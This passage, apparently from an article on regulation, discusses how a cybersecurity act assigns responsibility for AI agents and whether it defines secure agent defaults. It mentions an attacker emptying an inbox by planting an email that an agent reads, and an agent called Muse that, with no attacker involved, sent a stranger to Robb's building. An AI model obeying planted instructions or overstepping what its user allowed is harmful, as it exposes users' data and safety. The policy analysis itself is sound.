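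If a small company's app sends every request to a model that another firm designed and runs, it isn't obvious that this processing happens under the small company's responsibility. Open-source software that nobody offers commercially is largely exempt from the manufacturers' duties, so a project like OpenClaw could keep its permissive defaults, but a company selling a version of it could not rely on the exemption.

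The Act also doesn't define a secure default for an agent. Its requirements are about cybersecurity, such as protecting data from unauthorised access and limiting the ways an attacker can get in. A default that lets an attacker empty an inbox by planting an email would be hard to defend under those requirements. They apply less clearly to overreach. No attacker was involved when Muse sent a stranger to Robb's building, and Meta could argue, as it did in its own review, that its controls had worked.
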